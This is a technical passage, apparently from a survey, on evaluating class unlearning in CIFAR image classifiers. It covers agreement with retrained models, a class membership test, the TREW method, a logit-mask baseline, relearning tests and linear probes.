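Some versions of kappa are undefined on a forgotten class. Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether people and neural networks make mistakes on the same images, so they recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. For two classifiers with accuracies p_1 and p_2, the expected overlap is then p_1p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2). On a forgotten class, a retrained model and a successfully unlearned model both have an accuracy of zero. The expected and observed overlaps are therefore both 1, and kappa is again 0/0. The comparison has to use the predicted labels rather than whether each answer is correct.

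### Why the forgotten class needs its own figure

As with activation distance, an average over the whole test set can hide the forgotten class. Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, and the models agree on 95% of the images in each of the nine retained classes but on only 30% of the forgotten class. Overall agreement is

(9 × 95% + 30%) / 10 = 88.5%.

Even if the two models agreed on none of the forgotten images, their overall agreement would be 85.5%. With a hundred classes, as in CIFAR-100, the same rates of 95% on the remaining images and 30% on the forgotten ones give an overall agreement of 94.35%, which is hard to tell from 95%.

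Computing kappa over the whole test set doesn't solve this problem. With the predictions spread evenly over the nine remaining labels, chance agreement is only about 11%, so 88.5% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87.

High agreement on the retained classes is also nearly automatic. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that two models' rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree about an image only if at least one of them is wrong. If each classifies 95% of retained images correctly, they must agree on at least 90%, whatever the unlearning method did. On the forgotten class both error rates are 100%, so accuracy doesn't determine whether the models agree on every image, some or none.

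The survey describes a correction for this, which measures where the observed disagreement falls between the smallest and largest values that the two error rates allow. With error rates of 5% each, those values are 0 and 10%. The 5% disagreement on a retained class in the example is therefore halfway between them, which makes 95% agreement look much less impressive. On the forgotten class, the possible range is 0 to 100%, so the correction changes nothing.

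Andreou and colleagues build the separation into their evaluation software, which has three completeness scores. The score on the whole test set measures whether the two models behave alike in general, the score on the forgotten class measures forgetting, and the score on the retained classes measures whether the unlearned model is still useful.

Separate agreement rates are computed from fewer images, so they are noisier. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives an agreement rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, which raises the standard error to 5 points. A gap of three or four points between two methods on a single CIFAR-100 class could easily be noise, though averaging over several forgotten classes reduces that noise.

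### Which model to compare with

An agreement rate also depends on the reference model. After forgetting, agreement with the *original* model on the forgotten class should be low. If the original model labels 93 of the 100 cars "automobile" and the unlearned model never uses that label, the two can agree on at most the other 7. This limit follows from the forget accuracy of zero, so comparing with the original model adds almost no information.

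Low agreement with the *retrained* model is a departure from the target. It is a mistake to read it as successful forgetting, and the original model is the clearest counterexample. The retrained model never predicts the forgotten class, so every image that another model still labels correctly is a disagreement, and

agreement with the retrained model ≤ 1 − forget accuracy.

A model that has forgotten nothing will therefore have very low agreement with the retrained one, and unlearning should raise it. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Muizz and colleagues, the original models still labelled 81% of the test images from the forgotten classes correctly, so they could agree with the retrained models on at most 19%. The measured agreement was 10.0%.

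The next table applies both comparisons to the 100 photographs of cars, of which the retrained model calls 60 trucks and 40 ships.

| Model under test | Agreement with the original model | Agreement with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, unchanged | 100% | at most 7% |
| A model with the retrained model's labels | at most 7% | 100% |
| A model that calls every car a cat | at most 7% | 0% |

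Agreement with the original model is about equally low for the ideal result and for the model that calls every car a cat. Only the comparison with the retrained model distinguishes them. Muizz and colleagues use this comparison to interpret their results. Their own method closely matched the retrained model's accuracy but agreed with its predictions less often than two older methods did, and they write that this "counts against" their method.

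Without a retrained model, an experimenter can only judge whether the labels an unlearned model gives to forgotten images look reasonable. In *NOVO*, Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) designed a vision transformer that forgets a class when its owner withdraws the learned key for it. They tested it on the twenty broader groups of CIFAR-100 and recorded the most common new label for images from each forgotten group. They were concerned that if a model consistently labelled cats as trains, someone might guess what it had forgotten. Aquatic mammals were mostly labelled as fish, which seems reasonable. People were mostly labelled as non-insect invertebrates, which Roy and colleagues explain by saying that no similar group was left. That may be so, but a retrained model would have had the same groups available, and only its predictions could show whether it would also label people as invertebrates.

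### What can cause low agreement

Low agreement between an unlearned model and the retrained model on the forgotten class has four possible causes, which call for different checks.

- The unlearned model may still predict the old label. Forget accuracy shows this directly. If it is 50% and agreement is 30%, the old label accounts for 50 of the 70 points of disagreement. Among the images that did lose their old label, agreement is 30/50, or 60%, which is a fairer measure of whether they went to the right classes.

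- The model may have stopped using the old label but send the images to other classes than retraining would. The forgotten class's row shows this if the proportions differ, and the cross-tabulation shows it even if they match. Fine-tuning on random labels could easily have this effect. Muizz and colleagues attribute their own method's low agreement to the way it weakens some of the network's late units while leaving certain stored statistics unchanged.

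- The unlearning method may have damaged the model. A broken classifier also has a forget accuracy of zero, so the check is accuracy on the retained classes, preferably class by class. This is how LFSSD, one of the two older methods that Muizz and colleagues tested, failed when it had only a few images to work with. Average accuracy on the nine retained classes fell as low as 11%, about what a model would score by giving every image the same label. Damage can also be local. After Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny made a CIFAR-100 model forget willow trees, its accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47%, while the next largest drop for any class was 7 points.

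- Retrained models may disagree with one another. A car that looks about equally like a truck and a ship may get either label depending on the random seed. An unlearned model can then differ from the one retrained model in the experiment without differing from retrained models in general. The check is to retrain several times and measure how often those models agree among themselves.

To allow for randomness in training, Cao and Yang counted unlearning as complete if the unlearned system was consistent with any one of the systems that retraining could produce. That rule suits their proofs, where they could show that a particular retraining run would end in the same state. It is too lenient for experiments, because the best match among many retrained models is partly luck. A better test compares the unlearned model's average agreement with several retrained models to those models' average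 agreement with each other. If the retrained models agree with each other on 70% of cars, an unlearned model that agrees with them on 68% is close to the target of 70%.

An unlearned model can agree with retrained models more often than they agree with each other. Suppose retrained models label a certain car "truck" in 80% of runs and "ship" in the other 20%. Two retrained models agree about that car with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while an unlearned model that always labels it "truck" agrees with a retrained model with probability 0.8.

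## Where retrained classifiers send images of the forgotten class

Retrained models assign photographs of a forgotten class to some of the remaining labels more often than others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used this pattern first to test unlearning and then to develop an unlearning method. The first of their paper's several versions, *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram, 2025), includes results that help to show what the test measures.

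### Why cars become trucks

When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, it labelled most car images "truck". A model retrained without frogs also assigned frog images to a few of the remaining classes more often than to the others. In CIFAR-100, a model retrained without beavers mixed the features of beaver images with those of shrew images.

The gradient of the training loss explains much of this. For an automobile image, the gradient with respect to the truck logit is the probability that the model gives to "truck". Training on an automobile image therefore lowers the truck score, and does so most strongly when that probability is high. The original model trained on 5,000 automobile images in every pass over the data, while the retrained model trained on none. The retrained model only had to separate trucks from ships, cats and the other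 retained classes, and wheels and windscreens are enough for that.

A model retrained without automobiles therefore favours "truck" for automobile images more strongly than the original model's second choices would suggest. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis illustrates this with three classes, A, B and C, where B resembles A more than it resembles C. A model retrained on only A and C assigns most images of B to A, with much more certainty than the original model's probabilities for A and C imply.

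### A test that uses the nearest retained class

If retraining sends cars to "truck", a model that sends them elsewhere probably has a different history. The class membership test measures this with a single number per image:

1. Choose the retained class most similar to the forgotten one. For automobiles, this is truck.
2. Run the model on images of the nine retained classes and record the truck logit for each.
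3. Train a simple classifier to tell trucks from everything else using only that logit. In the first version of the paper this was a support vector machine, which with one input amounts to little more than a cut-off.
4. Apply the classifier to photographs of cars and count how many it takes for trucks.
5. Do the same with a retrained model and compare the two percentages.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 automobiles. The last column comes from a version that an outsider could run. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained the original model on half of the training set and treated the other half as public data. The attacker used that public half to produce one retrained model for comparison.

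| Model | What the method does | Cars taken for trucks | Outsider's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trains from scratch without automobiles | 90.1% | 83.1% |
| TREW | Fine-tunes towards a prediction of the retrained model's outputs | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set only | 76.7% | 66.8% |
| Random labels | Trains on automobile images with random labels | 35.2% | 26.1% |
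| SCRUB | Copies the original model's outputs except on forgotten data | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights most important for the forget set | 6.5% | 2.1% |

More common measures don't show most of these differences. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, random labels and SalUn all reduced forget accuracy to zero. An ordinary membership inference test classified between 95% and 97% of the forget set as unseen data for these three methods, compared with 100% for retrained models. SalUn and fine-tuning score almost the same on both measures but differ by 70 percentage points on the class membership test.

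A model with zero forget accuracy can therefore still differ detectably from a retrained model in how it redistributes its predictions. The low scores also show that the network still computes something that distinguishes cars from trucks, since the truck logit alone separates most of them after SalUn. This is unsurprising with random labels, because the method trains the network to label some cars as cats and others as ships, even though they all look more like trucks.

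An outsider can use the test to infer that a model was once trained on cars. In a face-recognition system, where each class is a person, the fact that the model was trained on someone could itself be private. But the outsider must already have photographs of the class, and the test does not recover training images or produce a working car detector. It also does not compare how well someone could build such a detector from the two models' features, which Gao and colleagues examine with linear probes.

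The way a model redistributes forgotten images could still help someone restore the class. The unlearned models that Dehghani and colleagues tested assigned forgotten images to retained classes with much lower confidence than they assigned images that belonged there. Their relearning test therefore treats low-confidence synthetic examples in each retained class as likely stand-ins for the forgotten class. The success of this attack has to be measured separately.

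### The score is an average, and higher is not always better

The class membership score has the same limitation as a row of a confusion matrix, because it measures how many cars pass as trucks but not which ones. Even with scores as close as the retrained model's 90.1% and TREW's 83.6%, the two models could disagree about up to 26% of the photographs, if every car that failed to pass in one model passed in the other.

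The closer a score is to the retrained model's, the better, so a higher score can be worse. A model that confidently labelled every car "truck" would score 100%, about ten points above the retrained model. In the outsider's version, TREW's 86.1% is too high, though only by three points.

A distance between output probabilities avoids the problem of pooling because it compares the two models on each image before averaging. Wang and colleagues used *total variation distance*, which is half the L1 distance described earlier and ranges from 0 to 1. Their average over the forgotten class was 0.049 for SalUn and 0.062 for fine-tuning. By this measure SalUn was slightly closer to the retrained model, although fine-tuning had done much better on the class membership test.

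Those distances are hard to reconcile with the test results in the same paper. At least 76% of the cars passed as trucks in the retrained model but not in the SalUn model. The total variation distance for an image is at least the difference between the two models' truck probabilities, so an average distance of 0.049 would require that difference to average less than about 0.065 on those cars. That could happen only if nearly all their truck probabilities were close to the cut-off. The published distances may therefore be on a different scale from the definition, perhaps because the calculation also divided by the number of classes.

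### How TREW predicts the retrained model's outputs

TREW starts from the original model and estimates what a retrained model would output for each automobile image, without needing to train one. It then fine-tunes the original model to produce those estimates.

The first step is to drop the forgotten label and renormalise, which means dividing the other probabilities by their sum. Call the result p̃(y) for each remaining label y. The second step tilts this distribution towards classes that resemble the forgotten one:

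q(y) = p̃(y) · exp(β s_y) / Σ_j p̃(j) · exp(β s_j)

Here s_y is a similarity score for class y, and β sets the strength of the tilt. With β = 0, q equals p̃, the original model's renormalised distribution. Among all distributions with the same average similarity score, q is the closest to p̃ in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The similarity scores come from the original model's output layer, which has one list of 512 weights for each class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compress each list to 32 numbers and compute the cosine similarity between each retained class and the forgotten one. When the forgotten class is automobile, the highest values are 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. A softmax then turns the similarities into scores that sum to one.

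Suppose the original model correctly classifies a photograph of a car but ranks "ship" second. The similarity scores are 0.40 for truck, 0.35 for ship and 0.25 for cat, and β is 10.

| | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's probabilities | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| After dropping "automobile" and renormalising | 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Multiplier, exp(10 s_y) | – | 54.6 | 33.1 | 12.2 |
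| After tilting and renormalising again | 0 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Renormalising alone would leave "ship" with the highest probability, because it keeps the remaining labels in the same order. The tilt moves "truck" ahead of "ship". TREW then trains the network with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, using the last row of the table as the target instead of a single correct label.

The similarity scores in this example are more unequal than the real ones. With the default settings for automobiles, the truck multiplier makes up 15% of the total over nine classes, compared with 11% if all the multipliers were equal. Even so, the tilt has a large effect on the class membership test:

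| β | Cars taken for trucks | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.7% |
| Retrained model | 90.1% | 94.6% |

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose β = 10 as the best balance between the two columns. They say β = 20 gives stronger protection but loses too much accuracy. But the score of 98.6% at β = 20 is further from the retrained model's than the 87.8% at β = 15, so β = 20 is a worse match in both score and accuracy.

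The tilt is the same for every photograph of a car, which seems crude because a convertible and a van do not resemble trucks equally. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore tried a variant that computes the similarities separately for each image, from the distance between its features and the average features of each class. It did worse, with only 65.6% of cars passing as trucks and slightly lower accuracy on the retained classes. They don't explain why. Matching the retrained model's labels car by car would not have improved the variant's score on this test.

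### Does the imitation reach the features?

TREW trains a model to reproduce an estimate of the retrained model's outputs, and the class membership test measures one of those outputs. The training optimizes for nearly the same thing the test measures, so a good score is weak evidence that anything has changed inside the network.

The first version of the paper shows this problem clearly. Wang and colleagues described their reweighting, which did not yet include a tilt, as working "without altering its internal representations". One variant kept all the original weights and added two small trainable layers, one in the middle of the network and one after the output. It came close to passing the test, classifying about 93% of cars as trucks, compared with almost 100% for the retrained model and 78% after fine-tuning. But it removed nothing from the original model, so anyone with access to the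 weights could delete the two added layers and recover that model, including its automobile class.

Another variant updated only the output layer and one block in the middle of the network, and 97% of cars passed. When Wang and colleagues updated the whole network towards the same target, only 49% passed. So the score depends heavily on details of the fine-tuning.

In the later paper, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues offer an answer to the objection. They plotted the features of test images with t-SNE, a technique that shows long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions, where close neighbours tend to stay close. In the retrained model, cars merged with trucks. TREW produced a similar plot, and it also merged beavers with shrews in CIFAR-100. After SalUn and a pruning method, cars still formed a fairly separate cluster. A third method scattered them with no clear pattern, and plain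 fine-tuning moved only some of them towards trucks.

These plots are evidence that TREW changes the features, which disabling one output score would not do. They also fit the test results, since the methods that kept cars in their own cluster had low scores. But t-SNE reduces 512 dimensions to two, so cars and trucks can overlap in the picture while a flat boundary in the full feature space still separates them, especially if they differ in a direction along which the features vary little. The plots also give no number to compare with a retrained model. An experimenter would need a linear probe to find out whether TREW has made cars harder to recognise from the features.

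Wang and colleagues acknowledged part of this, calling the distance and the class membership test "heuristic and attack-specific" and listing provable bounds on leakage as future work.

### Plausible destinations in confusion matrices

Other researchers have studied the same redistribution less formally, by checking whether forgotten images end up in sensible classes. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, did this for cats in CIFAR-10, using VGG11, a convolutional network. Their method finds directions in each layer's activations that the forgotten class uses but the retained classes mostly do not, and removes them from the weights. The unlearned model classified most cat images as dogs and many of the rest as other animals. The retrained model's confusion matrix looked similar.

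Roy and colleagues evaluated a vision transformer without comparing it to a retrained model. After forgetting large carnivores, it classified most images of them as large omnivores and herbivores. When it forgot either of CIFAR-100's two vehicle groups, it most often assigned that group's images to the other group. It assigned about 82% of the first group's images to the second.

The comparison by Kodge and colleagues is the stronger of the two because it includes a retrained model. But even a match with the retrained model's confusion matrix is limited evidence of unlearning. The original VGG11 already confused cats with dogs more than with any other class, so disabling only its cat score would probably have sent most cats to "dog" as well, while leaving every feature intact.

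Results from the method of Kodge and colleagues also show that a plausible matrix for one class does not guarantee a good score on the class membership test for another. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to automobiles in a ResNet-18, only about 6% of cars passed as trucks. The figure was 48% in the later outsider's version and 83% for the retrained model. These results do not contradict the cat experiment, which used a different class and network.

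The test has a weakness when a class has several near neighbours. After TREW removed willow trees from a CIFAR-100 model, the model classified 25% of willow tree images as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oak trees. If a retrained model spread them as widely, a test based on the single nearest class would not account for most of the images.

### Telling unlearned models from retrained ones

The class membership test checks for one particular difference between unlearned and retrained models, but an attacker could use any difference. Wang and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 with three unlearned and three retrained ResNet-18s. The attacker learned how each kind of model typically responds to forgotten images, then had to identify which kind had produced a given prediction. The attack was right 97.5% of the time for SalUn, 73% for fine-tuning and 68% for Wang and colleagues' own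 two-layer variant, compared with 50% for random guessing. The two-layer variant therefore left a detectable difference even though it was designed to imitate retrained outputs, but three models of each kind is a small sample.

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) presents the problem as a game in which an adversary receives a model and has to decide whether it came from an unlearning method or is a "mirror model", a control retrained without the forget set. The adversary uses existing scores for evaluating unlearning, such as membership inference, along with Kullback–Leibler divergence. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the adversary succeeded every time when the forget set was a whole class, and more than 60% of the time when it was a random selection of images.

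The gap between the two settings makes sense, because a method can make few errors when it removes a few random images. To remove a class, it must change the outputs for thousands of images to match those of a network that was never trained to distinguish cars from trucks.

An adversary can win the game by detecting a side effect of the unlearning method, or a sign that the method went too far, without finding any remaining information about the forgotten class. For example, the unlearned models of Muizz and colleagues scored far below their retrained models on membership inference. An adversary could easily tell the two apart, even though the unlearned models showed fewer signs of having trained on the forgotten images.

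## A masked output compared with three unlearning methods

A network can match many of a retrained model's predictions on a forgotten class even if none of its features have changed. Muizz and colleagues showed this in an appendix to *UnAct*, where they compared their method and two older ones with a trivial edit that blocks a single output. For each model, they measured the accuracy gap to retraining, top-1 agreement with the retrained model on the forgotten class, and how well a linear probe could identify that class from the penultimate-layer features.

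### Three methods and a mask

Muizz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with its twenty broader groups as labels. They removed five classes from each network, one at a time, and compared every result with a model retrained without that class. The five CIFAR-10 classes were airplane, bird, cat, dog and ship. All figures below are averages over five classes.

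The three unlearning methods edit the trained weights directly, without any further training:

- **SSD**, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) introduced in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, judging importance by the average squared gradient of the loss.
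- **LFSSD**, which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) introduced in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, applies the same rule but judges importance by a weight's effect on the squared length of the list of logits, so it needs no labels.
- **UnAct** finds the channels in the network's last block that respond most strongly to the forgotten images, shrinks the weights leading into and out of them, and can repeat this for several rounds.

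On CIFAR-10, SSD changed a weight only if it was more than eight times as important to the forget set as to the whole training set. A weight twenty times as important shrank to a twentieth of its value. In each of twenty rounds, UnAct picked about six of the 512 channels and cut their weights to 1% of their value.

The trivial edit is a *logit mask*, which disables the forgotten class's score, as in the earlier automobile example. It sets the class's 512 output weights to zero and its bias to −10,000. Applying the mask requires only the class's index and no images. It changes 513 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, while the three unlearning methods changed 3% to 5% of them on CIFAR-10.

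The mask changes nothing before the output layer, so the masked model's penultimate features are exactly as far from the retrained model's as the original model's are. Masking is an extreme case of what Dehghani and colleagues call superficial forgetting, in which a method suppresses a class's logit but leaves the earlier layers largely unchanged.

### The accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the difference between a model's test accuracy and the retrained model's on the forgotten class, plus the same difference on the retained classes. The table gives it in percentage points.

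| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.7 | 89.5 | 81.4 |
| Logit mask | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SSD | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| LFSSD | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| UnAct | 0.08 | 0.79 | 1.14 |

The mask came second on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, by 0.01 points each time, and first on CIFAR-100. All four edits reduced forget accuracy to zero, the same as the retrained model's, so only the retained classes contribute to the gap. A mask cannot lower accuracy on those classes. If the original model labelled a photograph of a truck correctly, "truck" already had the highest score and keeps it. If the model mistook the truck for a ship, and "ship" is the masked class, the photograph may now get the right label.

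On CIFAR-10, the original model averaged 95.16% accuracy on the retained classes and the retrained models 95.60%. Masking closed most of that difference. A small gap therefore shows that a model has stopped predicting the class and still recognises the others, and Muizz and colleagues say they use it only to show this.

### Agreement without any change to the features

The next table adds agreement on test images of the forgotten class, and the probe's results on CIFAR-100.

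| Model | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-100 | Probe AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 100% | 0.956 |
| Logit mask | 62.4% | 45.0% | 0.981 |
| SSD | 65.5% | 39.6% | 0.979 |
| LFSSD | 62.5% | 43.2% | 0.979 |
| UnAct | 31.4% | 27.8% | 0.985 |

On CIFAR-20 the mask's agreement was 46.0%, and UnAct again had the lowest agreement of the four.

The mask keeps the remaining labels in their original order, so if the original model classified a photograph correctly, the masked model outputs the original model's second-ranked label. The masked model's agreement with the retrained model therefore mostly measures how often that label is the retrained model's top label. On CIFAR-10, the two labels matched for 62.4% of forgotten images, even though the mask did no unlearning in the features.

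Of the mask's 45.0% agreement with the retrained model on CIFAR-100, 10 points come from images that the original model already misclassified in the same way as the retrained model. The other 35 points come from the 81% of images whose predicted label the mask removes. On those images, the original model's second choice matches the retrained model's prediction about 43% of the time.

An unlearning method's agreement with the retrained model should count as evidence of more than suppression only if it is higher than that of the mask, which removes nothing from the features. Neither LFSSD nor SSD had a consistent advantage over the mask. On CIFAR-10, LFSSD's agreement was 0.1 points higher than the mask's, a difference of about five of the 5,000 test images, and SSD's was 3.1 points higher. On CIFAR-100, SSD's agreement was 5.4 points lower than the mask's, a difference of 27 of the 500 images.

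The mask probably disagrees with retraining partly because its output probabilities are the renormalised ones that TREW starts from. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that these understate how strongly retrained models favour similar classes. Adding TREW's tilt to the mask might make it agree more often, but would still leave every feature in place.

### Equally readable features

Muizz and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's penultimate features to tell the forgotten class from the others. They measured its performance by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random image of the forgotten class than to a random image of another class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

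An AUROC of 0.98 measures how well the probe ranks forgotten images above others, not the share of images it classifies correctly. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images of the forgotten class and 9,900 of other classes. At 0.98, a forgotten image ranks below about 200 of those 9,900 on average, so many of the probe's top 100 images could belong to other classes.

No method brought the AUROC below about 0.98 on any dataset. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.992 for the original model, the mask and SSD, and 0.991 for LFSSD. On CIFAR-20 all the unlearned models scored between 0.989 and 0.991. The mask's score has to equal the original model's because their features are identical.

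The retrained models scored 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.972 on CIFAR-20, because features learned from other classes also separate the missing one. Muizz and colleagues conclude that the probe cannot rank the methods. However, the small differences are all in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the probe put 0.8% of pairs in the wrong order for both SSD and the original model, compared with 2.3% for the retrained models. SSD seems to have left the class as readable as it was before unlearning, and slightly more readable than it is after retraining.

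Agreement with the retrained model therefore does not indicate how readable the forgotten class remains in the features. The mask reached fairly high agreement without removing anything from the features, so a similar figure for SSD or LFSSD is not evidence that they removed anything. UnAct's agreement on CIFAR-10 was half the mask's, but its features were about as readable. Its low agreement shows that it gave forgotten images different labels than the retrained model did, but not whether it removed more or less of the class than the other methods.

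The probe rescales every feature to the same spread before fitting, which favours this result because it undoes any uniform shrinking. If UnAct cut a feature to 1% of its size and did nothing else, the probe would restore it completely. The rescaling seems fair in a test of removal, because anyone with access to the features could do the same.

### Why UnAct sends images elsewhere

A simplified network shows how an edit can change an image's new label without making the features less readable. Suppose that the network has two features, wheels and metal, and that a photograph of a car gives them the values 4 and 3. The output layer computes

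automobile = 2 × wheels + metal = 11
truck = 1.5 × wheels + 0.5 × metal = 7.5
ship = 1.2 × metal = 3.6

Masking "automobile" leaves "truck" with the highest score. Suppose an edit instead cuts the output weights of the most active feature, wheels, to 1% of their original values. The scores become 3.08, 1.56 and 3.6, so the model classifies the car as a ship. Both edits leave the feature activations at 4 and 3, so a probe would recognise cars equally well after either.

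UnAct could easily have this effect, because it ranks channels by how strongly they respond to the forgotten class and does not check whether a similar class depends on them too. It also shrinks the weights that lead into each channel. Those weights feed a normalisation step that uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit the weaker signal. Muizz and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this mismatch.

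Their other results suggest the cause may be more complicated. They repeated UnAct's edits on the same channels but changed only the outgoing weights or only the incoming ones. On CIFAR-100, the outgoing edit left 41.4% of forgotten images with their old label, and overall agreement was 25.8%. All of that agreement must come from the other 58.6% of images, so the agreement rate among them was 44%, about the same as the mask's. The incoming edit left at least a fifth of images with their old label, and overall agreement was 29.6%, so agreement among the rest was at least 37%.

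The full edit changed the label of every forgotten image that still had it, and its agreement was only 27.8%. So neither half of the edit fully explains the drop on this dataset. The comparison is rough because the images that lose their label after a weaker edit may also be the ones whose new label is easiest to match.

### Relearning does not follow agreement

Muizz and colleagues also ran a relearning test on SSD, UnAct and the retrained models. They fine-tuned each model for ten steps, with five images of the forgotten class in each step and some retained images mixed in. The table gives forget accuracy after this fine-tuning.

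| Dataset | Retrained | SSD | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.0% | 41.3% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 40.2% | 83.6% |

Agreement with the retrained model did not predict how quickly the class was relearned. UnAct agreed with the retrained model less often than SSD did on all three datasets, but it relearned the class more slowly than SSD on two of them and much faster on the third.

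The retrained models learned almost nothing from the same images, so both methods also left something behind that retraining does not. The probe, which was trained on all of the class's training images, barely detected this difference.

A logit mask would do very well on this relearning test because training would barely change the masked bias. The learning rate was 0.01, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that bias cannot exceed 1 in size, so ten plain gradient steps would raise the bias from −10,000 by at most 0.1. The mask would therefore look like the most thorough method, although anyone could undo it by fitting a new output row.

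### How far the figures reach

The demonstration with the mask does not depend on the size of the experiment, because the mask leaves the features unchanged in any network. The agreement rates are less certain, because they come from one small architecture, 32-by-32-pixel images, and a single configuration of each method.

Muizz and colleagues used the test images to choose each configuration, picking the one with the smallest accuracy gap from about a hundred. SSD's result depends heavily on that choice. On CIFAR-10, raising its threshold from 8 to 10 increased the gap from 0.29 to 93.5 points because the model then forgot almost nothing. At the higher threshold, its agreement with the retrained model could have been at most a few per cent. Several UnAct settings had nearly equal gaps but could have sent the forgotten images to different labels. For example, editing a quarter of the channels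 once gave a gap of 0.15 points, compared with 0.08 for the selected setting, which used twenty rounds.

All the experiments also used a single random seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 ResNet-18s from different seeds on each of CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 and applied SSD to them with fixed settings. In their whole-class experiments, the variance of retained accuracy between seeds averaged 120, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Some classes varied far more than others, and choosing settings for each dataset might have reduced the variation. Even so, differences of a tenth of a point between methods on one seed mean very little. Lanyon and colleagues did not measure agreement, but UnAct's shortfall of 31 points against the mask on CIFAR-10 is much harder to attribute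 to chance than SSD's lead of 3 points.

With one seed, there was also only one retrained model for each forgotten class, so there is no baseline for judging SSD's 65.5% agreement or the mask's 62.4% on CIFAR-10. Both would be close to the baseline if retrained models agreed with one another on about 65% of forgotten images, but far below it if they agreed on 90%.

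## What linear probes recover from unlearned and retrained models

Linear probes need a baseline as much as agreement rates do, because features learned from other classes can also separate the forgotten one. Muizz and colleagues' probe did almost equally well on every model, including UnAct's. Gao and colleagues used a harder probing task, on which models differ by up to 30 points.

### Two tests on frozen features

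Gao and colleagues trained their probe on penultimate-layer features from the whole training set with the true labels, including all 5,000 images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The probe chooses among all ten classes, and its score is the share of the forgotten class's test images that it labels correctly. Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

Their second test has no weights to fit. It averages the features φ(x) of each class's images to get a class centre μ_k, and then assigns a test image to the class with the nearest centre:

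ŷ(x) = argmin_k ‖φ(x) − μ_k‖

This *nearest-class-centre* test detects the forgotten class only if its images still lie closer to their own average than to any other class's average. The more flexible probe can also detect a class that is widely spread or differs from its neighbours in a single weak feature.

Gao and colleagues removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18, covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes and five CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives average accuracy (%) on test images of the forgotten class. UNSIR trains on noise designed to raise the loss on the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained images. NegGrad+ raises the loss on forgotten images while lowering it on retained ones. SVD is Kodge and colleagues' method.

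| Model | CIFAR-10: own output | CIFAR-10: probe | CIFAR-10: nearest centre | CIFAR-100: probe | CIFAR-100: nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 85.2 | 70.4 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 77.8 | 85.6 |
| Random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 87.2 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
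| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 67.2 | 41.4 |
| SVD | 0 | 61.8 | 34.5 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

On CIFAR-10, all six unlearning methods reduced forget accuracy to zero or nearly zero, but the probe still recognised more than 60% of the forgotten images. After unlearning with random labels or SalUn, it recognised almost as many as before. Gao and colleagues also tracked one random-label run on the airplane class from start to finish. Forget accuracy fell to zero within the first few steps, while the results of the two feature tests hardly changed.

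### Why a retrained model can separate a class it never trained on

Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained models' 77.4% on CIFAR-10 to transfer, the tendency of features learned for one task to be useful for another.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose a retrained network has one feature for wheels and one for a cargo bed. A car gives the values (4, 0), a truck (4, 3) and a ship (0, 1). The output layer computes

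truck = 2 × wheels + cargo bed
ship = 5 − wheels

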